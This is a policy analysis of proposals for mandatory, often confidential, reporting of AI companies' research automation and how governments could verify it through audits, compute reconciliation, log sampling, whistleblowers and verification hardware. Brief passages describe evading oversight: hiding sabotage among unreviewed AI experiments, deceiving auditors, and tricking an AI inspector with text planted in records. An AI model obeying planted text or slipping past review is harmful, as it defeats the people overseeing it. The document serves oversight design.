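In their Institute for Progress report, Fist and colleagues divide the useful information into five categories. The first covers the science of AI, such as how much each stage of training contributes to progress. The second covers models' ability to do research tasks, from debugging code to setting a team's direction. The third covers what each company does, including its staffing, its use of computing, and the gap between its internal and public models. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish all three, but they "do not recommend legal mandates" for this.

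The other two categories are risk management, including incidents, and "model behavior specifications", the documents that set out the values and rules a company trains its models to follow. For these categories, they do want Congress to act. They think the FRONTIER Act and other pending bills would be effective for risk management, but that the specifications need a new law.

| Information | Fist and colleagues | ARI |
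|---|---|---|
| AI's share of a company's research | Voluntary and public | Mandatory, quarterly and confidential |
| How often people review AI's work | Voluntary and public | Mandatory, quarterly and mostly confidential |
| Safety frameworks | Mandatory and public | Mandatory and public, with minimum standards |
| Incidents | Mandatory, to the government | Mandatory, to the government |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
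| Model behaviour specifications | Mandatory and public | No requirement |

Fist and colleagues argue that open publication used to be normal. In 2020 OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail, and in 2022 Google published research on how a model's abilities depend on its size, data and computing. They want employees to press their companies to resume this practice, partly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outside experts could then build forecasts from the data and correct one another's mistakes. Voluntary publication needs no new office, which fits one of their general criteria for AI policy, that it should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused.

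Others also prefer a voluntary approach. In October, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed a voluntary agreement between the White House and several AI companies as a path to self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. But some senators want to make disclosure a legal duty. A measure reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

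Events since August give the voluntary approach some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed figures in September without being legally required to, but they chose different measures, and Google has published nothing comparable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. If a company's research suddenly accelerated, its figures would matter most, but publishing them could help rivals catch up, so the company would be most tempted to publish nothing that quarter.

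### Public and confidential disclosure

A large advantage of publishing filings is that outsiders can check them. If a listed company files a misleading quarterly report, investors, journalists and competitors can all notice. But only officials and the examiners they appoint would see ARI's full filings, so if they missed or ignored a warning, nobody else could raise it.

The Trump administration's record gives some reason to worry about this. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finished in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for related documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce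 key documents. If officials treat the filings the same way, the public may not even learn whether companies are submitting them.

A confidential filing can include details that a company would not publish, such as how it is dividing its computing power in the current quarter. It also avoids alarming competitors into a race, a danger that Charnock and colleagues point out in a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

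Their paper covers what internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards surround them, and who governs that use. ARI's filing is organized around the research process rather than individual models, so the invented developer above could complete every row of its table without mentioning that an unreleased model does most of the work. Under ARI's plan, officials would have to learn about that model from the company's safety framework or from examiners. Adding a list of the models in internal use to the form would be a small change that closes most of this gap.

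The US-Chinese agreement proposed in "AI 2040", which *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses, would go much further than either think tank's proposal. Anyone could see the training code, designs and results that AI researchers see, and could run the same experiments. Without such an agreement, a company that opened its research this way would be giving it to competitors who kept their own work secret.

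Charnock and colleagues favour a more practical compromise, in which regulators get the details and the public gets summaries later. For ARI's filing, this could mean publishing each company's main percentages two quarters after regulators receive them. The figures would then be less useful to rivals, but outside researchers could still follow the trend and ask what officials had done about it.

### Objections to a mandatory filing

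Companies will object that the filings contain trade secrets. A breakdown of how a company uses its computing power could show a rival which stage of training is producing the best results, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment for a similar reason. Fist and colleagues consider such concerns manageable, except for new breakthroughs. They think most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical facts, and that the public interest in how far a company has automated its research outweighs the commercial sensitivity. They are arguing for publication, but their argument applies more strongly to a filing that only the government can read. A filing could still leak, or an official who has read it could take a job at a competitor. ARI would restrict such moves for examiners, and Congress could extend the restriction to everyone who reads the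 filings.

Foreign spies are a more serious concern, because one government office would hold figures from every leading American developer. The filings would not need to contain model weights, code or training methods, and companies would keep the underlying records. Even so, a thief could learn from the invented table that people examine only 15 per cent of the AI's experiments, and decide to hide sabotage among the rest. The office that collected Biden's AI reports was still asking for more secure computers in 2024, so Congress would need to pay for a secure system before the first filing.

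The cost to companies should be small. The Commerce Department estimated 330 hours a year for its 2024 rule. If ARI's filing took ten times as long, at $200 an hour, it would cost $660,000 a year, less than 1 per cent of the $100 million that the smallest covered company spends on training. Sorting computing jobs by purpose could add a larger initial cost.

The politics may be harder. Strauss and colleagues note that the Trump administration has pushed to move listed companies away from quarterly reporting. Half-yearly filings would be too infrequent for AI research. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled every month, and at that rate it would grow 64-fold between reports.

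Officials could also use the filings against companies they dislike. On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the Defense Department had acted illegally when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term it had previously used only for entities tied to foreign adversaries. The court found that the label was retaliation against Anthropic for insisting that its models not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans (Faegre Drinker, 2026). An administration with similar motives could treat one company's early report as an emergency and overlook a rival's.

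ARI's blueprint has some protection against this. Every company would cover the same subjects on the same schedule, and an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. But the regulator could still order an examination whenever it thought a filing warranted one, which leaves much room for favouritism. Courts can stop retaliation, as the Anthropic case shows, but a company may not know it is being singled out if its competitors' treatment is secret. The law could require the regulator to tell Congress how often it examined each company and why.

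The last objection is that a reporting duty discourages companies from studying their own research speed. If the four days begin when a company discovers a material change, a company that does not look for such changes has nothing to report. The quarterly filing limits this problem because the company must calculate the required figures and keep the records behind them. But it could still skip optional studies, such as a trial of how much faster its teams work with AI.

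ARI's protection for truthful disclosure would help only a little with this. The government could not penalise a company for the disclosure alone, but the disclosure could still lead to stricter reporting duties, or show that the company had crossed a threshold at which its own framework requires it to stop. Removing those consequences would defeat much of the purpose of the filing. The regulator could instead make every company calculate the main figures monthly, and count the four days from when those figures show a change. It could also require a yearly estimate of research speedup, with the method and the range of uncertainty, so that no company could benefit from not studying the question.

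## How a government could check what a company reports

A company required to calculate its figures may still report incorrect ones. Officials could compare the figures with computing records, sample work logs, interview staff or send in outside auditors, and each check finds different errors. Several need no new technology, but the US office best placed to carry them out has a budget of about $10 million a year and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

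### How a report can be wrong

The fictional developer in the last section reported that people examined 15 per cent of the results from its autonomous AI experiments. The table shows how that filing could mislead officials and which check would be most likely to reveal the problem.

| Problem | Example | Best check | Why the check could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The company knows that people examined only 5 per cent | Compare the filing with a random sample of work logs | Someone may have altered the logs |
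| Omission | The filing leaves out a second cluster where agents run experiments | Compare the company's chips with the work it reports, and protect employees who speak up | Officials and most staff may not know the cluster exists |
| Favourable definition | The company counts a result as examined if someone opened the file | Interview staff, and fix the definition by regulation | Staff may consider the company's definition normal |
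| Honest mismeasurement | The company overestimates how many researcher hours AI replaced | Repeat the measurement with another method | There may be no reliable method |

The last two problems have occurred without anyone lying. The share of Anthropic's code written by AI depended on which code the company counted, and developers in METR's early trial overestimated how much AI sped them up.

Better measurement methods can correct honest mistakes that penalties cannot. A centre within NIST, the US federal standards agency, has drafted guidance called "Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift". SI stands for "super intelligence", and uplift means how much AI improves what people can do. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027. If companies all measured uplift the same way, officials could at least tell whether two estimates differed because of the companies or because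 of their methods.

### What an outside auditor could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for outside checks. It proposes that independent experts use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled but never see an internal research model with much wider permissions.

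The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, some internal documents, a few key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
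| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training logs, compute records, safety documents, staff from several teams | Sloppy practice and selective use of favourable results | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs, any process or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
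| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Even fairly small hidden training runs and inference jobs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to find intentional fraud. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone and that the sampled areas are typical.

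A government that wanted to check a research filing would need at least AAL-2, the lowest level that includes compute records. An AAL-2 auditor could discover, for example, that people examined 5 per cent of results when the company had reported 15 per cent, but would probably not find a cluster that the company had left out of its records.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and use of interviews and internal data. In October 2026, METR reported that outsiders with deep access to OpenAI's internal monitoring had found gaps in it.

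The plan covers four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An audit limited to these risks might not check whether a company had reported its research automation correctly, so a law would have to add this to the auditor's task. The auditor would need mostly the same access for this check.

Companies will worry about their trade secrets, so auditors could work on company premises or on monitored laptops, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material. Companies already use similar arrangements when they let a possible buyer examine their records. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test a way of protecting both the model and the evaluator's test, though only on small AI systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access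 without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

### Keeping auditors independent

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a more lenient one next time. The auditor knows this, even if the fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to move away from direct payment by the audited company, and make payment from another source a condition of AAL-3. They also propose several other safeguards:

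- Lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team discloses any they hold.
- People wait for a set period before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.
- Audit firms do not also sell consulting services to the companies they audit.
- Contracts follow standard terms, so that companies cannot shop for an auditor who asks for less access.

In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. This limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few clients. A firm whose only clients were five developers would get 20 per cent of its fees from each if they all paid the same. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that firms could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

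Many of the people who understand AI systems best have worked at an AI company or own shares in one, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Barring all of them from audits could leave too few auditors. As a compromise, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor but not lead the audit.

### Government examiners and licensed verifiers

ARI would start with government examiners instead of private auditors because it sees no healthy market for private verification yet. A standing team would examine each developer's safety practices, much as the US Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks. Other government staff would test the models. Both are necessary because testers can find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did not respond, while examiners can find that the company never ran the test.

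A permanent team could notice changes that happen between filings. In the last section's example, the share of experiment results that people examined fell from 15 to 6 per cent within weeks. An examiner who regularly spoke to the researchers might have noticed the drop before the company did. Examiners would also learn what a company means by "autonomous" or "examined". But after several years they could start to see one company's habits as normal, so ARI would rotate the teams.

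The government may not have enough examiners if the number of developers and models grows. ARI would then bring in accredited private verifiers, one area of risk at a time:

1. Government examiners do all the work.
2. The government and a verifier chosen by the developer each examine the company.
3. Two verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

If the two examinations reach very different conclusions, the regulator would review them. This would make it harder for a company to benefit from a lenient verifier, because the company does not choose the second one. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator manages, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The government would always do some examinations itself, partly so that it could still judge the verifiers' work.

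The regulator would inspect the verifiers, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of listed companies. Congress created that board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", but they would make it a non-profit body whose standards need government approval. They hope such a body could adapt faster than an agency, and that private auditors would spare governments from supplying all the technical expertise.

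Government examiners seem the better way to start checking research figures, because there are only a few companies to cover and the examiners could compare confidential filings across all of them. The FRONTIER Act would instead have each very large developer hire a licensed verifier. That approach depends on a market for verifiers, which ARI does not think exists.

### Reconciling the computing total

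An examiner could start with a company's computing power, which is easier to measure than its ideas. For example, a company with 100,000 chips might file a report covering 90 days.

1. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they can perform 10²⁰.
2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.
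3. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster delivers about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. The company's filing accounts for 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, experiments, internal inference and customer use.
5. The difference is about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 16 per cent of the total.

The gap is enough computing to train a model five times above the European threshold. By the same generous formula, it could instead run about 330,000 copies of the 200-billion-parameter model (see the section on compute thresholds) for the whole 90 days. But the gap is smaller than the 30 per cent error the European Commission accepts in estimates of training compute, and it could have an innocent cause.

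| Possible cause | What would account for the whole gap | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips ran less efficiently | Average utilisation of 33 per cent instead of 40 | Performance data from the chips, and electricity use |
| The cluster stood idle | About 15 days without work | Maintenance logs and electricity bills |
| Some chips were elsewhere or rented out | About 16,000 chips | Delivery records, an inventory and rental contracts |
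| The company left work out | A large training run, or many AI agents | The list of computing jobs, saved model versions and interviews |

The list of jobs would probably be the most useful record. Large clusters use software called a scheduler to assign work to chips, and it can record who started each job, when, and on how many chips. The examiner could use these records to count chip-hours, which do not depend on utilisation. The cluster had 216 million of them (100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days). At 40 per cent utilisation, the filing accounts for about 181 million. If the scheduler lists jobs for all 216 million, the examiner can look for the jobs that used the 35 million chip-hours the filing does not account for. If it lists jobs for only 181 million, the examiner can check the electricity records to see whether the remaining chips were idle.

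A company could cheat by deleting jobs from the list, so it is useful to check the list against records the company does not control, such as those from an electricity supplier or a cloud provider. Brundage and colleagues warn that computing power is technically difficult to account for and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take companies' claims on trust. The method also depends on the examiner knowing about every cluster, because an examiner cannot notice missing work from an unknown data centre.

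Even a perfect match would not show how much research AI does. An experiment that runs on 1,000 of these chips for ten hours uses about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, whether a person or an AI designed it. If an AI agent processed a million tokens while designing it, the design took only about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on the same 200-billion-parameter model. That is roughly one part in 36,000 of the experiment's computing, far too little to notice in a total. The examiner has to look at how the work was done to find out who designed the experiment.

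### Sampling logs and interviewing staff

When an AI agent plans an experiment, its log can contain the researcher's instructions, the agent's proposals and any later corrections. The examiner can check a random sample of these logs instead of reading them all. The invented developer reported 40,000 outputs from autonomous experiments and said people had examined 15 per cent of them. In a random sample of 400 outputs, the examiner should find about 60 with signs of human review. If only 40 have them, the reported figure is very unlikely to be right, because a correct figure would produce a count that low less than 1 per cent of the time. At 15 minutes per output, this check would take 100 hours.

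To find omissions, the examiner should pick jobs from the scheduler or changes from the company's codebase, then check where each one appears in the filing. A sample drawn from the filing's own records cannot include work that the company left out.

Examiners will not be able to tell from some logs who designed an experiment. If a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run became unstable, and the agent plans 50 experiments, one examiner might credit the researcher with the design and another might credit the AI. Two examiners could classify the same sample separately to find out how often they disagree. If they disagree on a fifth of the cases, officials should not treat a change of three percentage points between quarters as strong evidence of a real change.

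Interviews are better for finding out what a company's terms mean in practice. Engineers might admit, for example, that the human review their company requires is often only a glance. Brundage and colleagues include interviews at AAL-2 partly to compare written policy with what people do. An examiner should speak separately to the person who calculated a figure, the researchers it describes and the engineers who run the cluster. If the company chooses all the interviewees, it can choose people who know little. At AAL-3 auditors can interview anyone relevant, and at AAL-4 they can do so at short notice.

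Interviews are much less reliable for measuring research speedup, because people misjudge it. An examiner could check the company's calculation and the data behind it, but someone would still have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

### Penalties and whistleblowers

How well a penalty deters false reporting depends on its size and the chance of being caught. Suppose a company expects an honest report to bring restrictions that would cost it $50 million. If the penalty for a false report is $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is only $100,000. Audits raise the chance of detection. But even if detection were certain, a $1 million penalty would not deter the company, although damage to its reputation might.

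Under ARI's plan, officials would have to prove that someone knew a statement was false. The plan would also have each company name an officer responsible for its safety framework. A law could require that officer to sign the quarterly filing, which would give someone a personal reason to ask how the company produced the numbers. Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that financial audits improved when the lead auditor had to sign them, which is some evidence for this approach. ARI's penalty for failing to keep records is just as important, because otherwise a company could avoid punishment for a false figure by deleting the data behind it.

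An employee may know about an omission that no auditor would think to look for. A secret cluster needs people to buy, maintain and use its chips, and any of them could report it. California's SB 53 protects employees who report activities that they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law, as Fist and colleagues explain. This protection may not help someone who knows only that a company has understated its research speedup, since SB 53 does not require companies to report that figure.

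The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report AI security vulnerabilities, violations of the law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. If Congress also made research filings mandatory, the bill could protect an employee who reported a knowingly false filing as a violation of the law. Without that requirement, the employee would have to connect the false filing to a danger. Like the other pending federal bills, it will lapse in January unless it becomes law first.

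At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues also propose rewards for people who reveal unreported computing. A reward could persuade someone who has legal protection but still expects that speaking up would end their career in a small industry. Many AI company employees are cautious even about expressing views their employers share. Nearly a quarter of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day stayed anonymous.

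Whistleblowers are less likely to reveal a favourable definition that everyone at the company accepts, or a mistake that nobody has noticed. They may also become less useful as automation increases, because fewer people will see the work.

### Verification hardware

Special hardware could let officials check some claims without trusting the company's staff or seeing its secrets. Fist and colleagues describe four approaches:

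- **Meters in data centres** record limited data such as power use. Training tends to draw more power, in large coordinated peaks, while inference can be lower and steadier. A company might disguise one as the other, though this would probably cost it some efficiency.
- **Secure features in chips** report facts about the code they are running. Some modern chips can already do this to a limited extent.
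- **Spot checks** rerun a small random selection of computing jobs to see whether the results match what the company declared. If 1 per cent of jobs were falsely described, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.
- **AI inspectors** read sensitive records, give officials a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then have their memory wiped. A company could try to trick the inspector with text planted in its records.

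Most of these tools would be better at confirming a computing total than at measuring research automation. Power readings might show whether computing was used for training or inference, but probably not whether the inference served customers or the company's own research agents. A spot check could confirm that an experiment ran as described, but not who thought of it. An AI inspector could in principle read the logs and classify thousands of experiments, if officials had good reason to trust its judgement.

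None of the four methods is mature. Fist and colleagues write that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on AI verification. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Fist and colleagues propose that government, industry and philanthropists form a consortium to fund test equipment, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre.

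A domestic reporting law does not have to wait for this hardware. Fist and colleagues think the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce rules inside the United States today. Verification hardware matters more for an agreement with China, because neither government could take the other's companies to court or easily send examiners into their data centres.

### Staff and money

The US government's main centre for testing AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Institute for Progress counts about $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it includes part of a $10 million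 loan from a government technology fund.

The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The comparison implies that its budget is about $80 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

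Staff numbers are harder to compare. NIST describes CAISI's teams as small. The Institute for Progress has proposed 184 staff and $84 million a year for the centre. At that ratio of staff to spending, $10 million to $15 million would pay for about 20 to 35 people, and the British budget for about 175. These are rough estimates based on spending, and salaries and computing costs differ between the two countries.

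One AAL-2 audit of each of the five best-resourced developers would cost at least $5 million in total, or half of CAISSI's yearly allocation. Continuous AAL-3 oversight of all five, at $3 million per company, would cost $15 million a year, more than the whole allocation. Developers could pay for the audits through fees, but the government would still need people who could judge the results.

Several proposals would give the centre more money. NIST (2026) planned to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. Representative Jay Obernolte has said the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding passed the House science committee on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by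 House Science* (2026).

More money would not necessarily pay for examiners. The Institute for Progress's $84 million plan covers bringing expertise into government, developing tests and standards, monitoring AI progress, and sharing the findings, but not examining a company's internal records. In August, Fist and colleagues added that CAISI should place staff inside frontier companies, where those staff could learn about major research projects and internal deployments. They called $84 million a minimum and expected a coordinated response to research automation to need substantially more.

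The centre's independence is also in doubt. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent leader by November, according to ABC News. In June Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test findings. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

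Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics told ABC News that it could also lead officials to change or suppress findings in deference to the industry. This would be especially harmful when filings are confidential, because the public could not check the centre's conclusions against the evidence. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the centre to send its full findings to the relevant committees, and by giving it legal authority to demand records, so that its access did not depend on good relations with the companies it checks.
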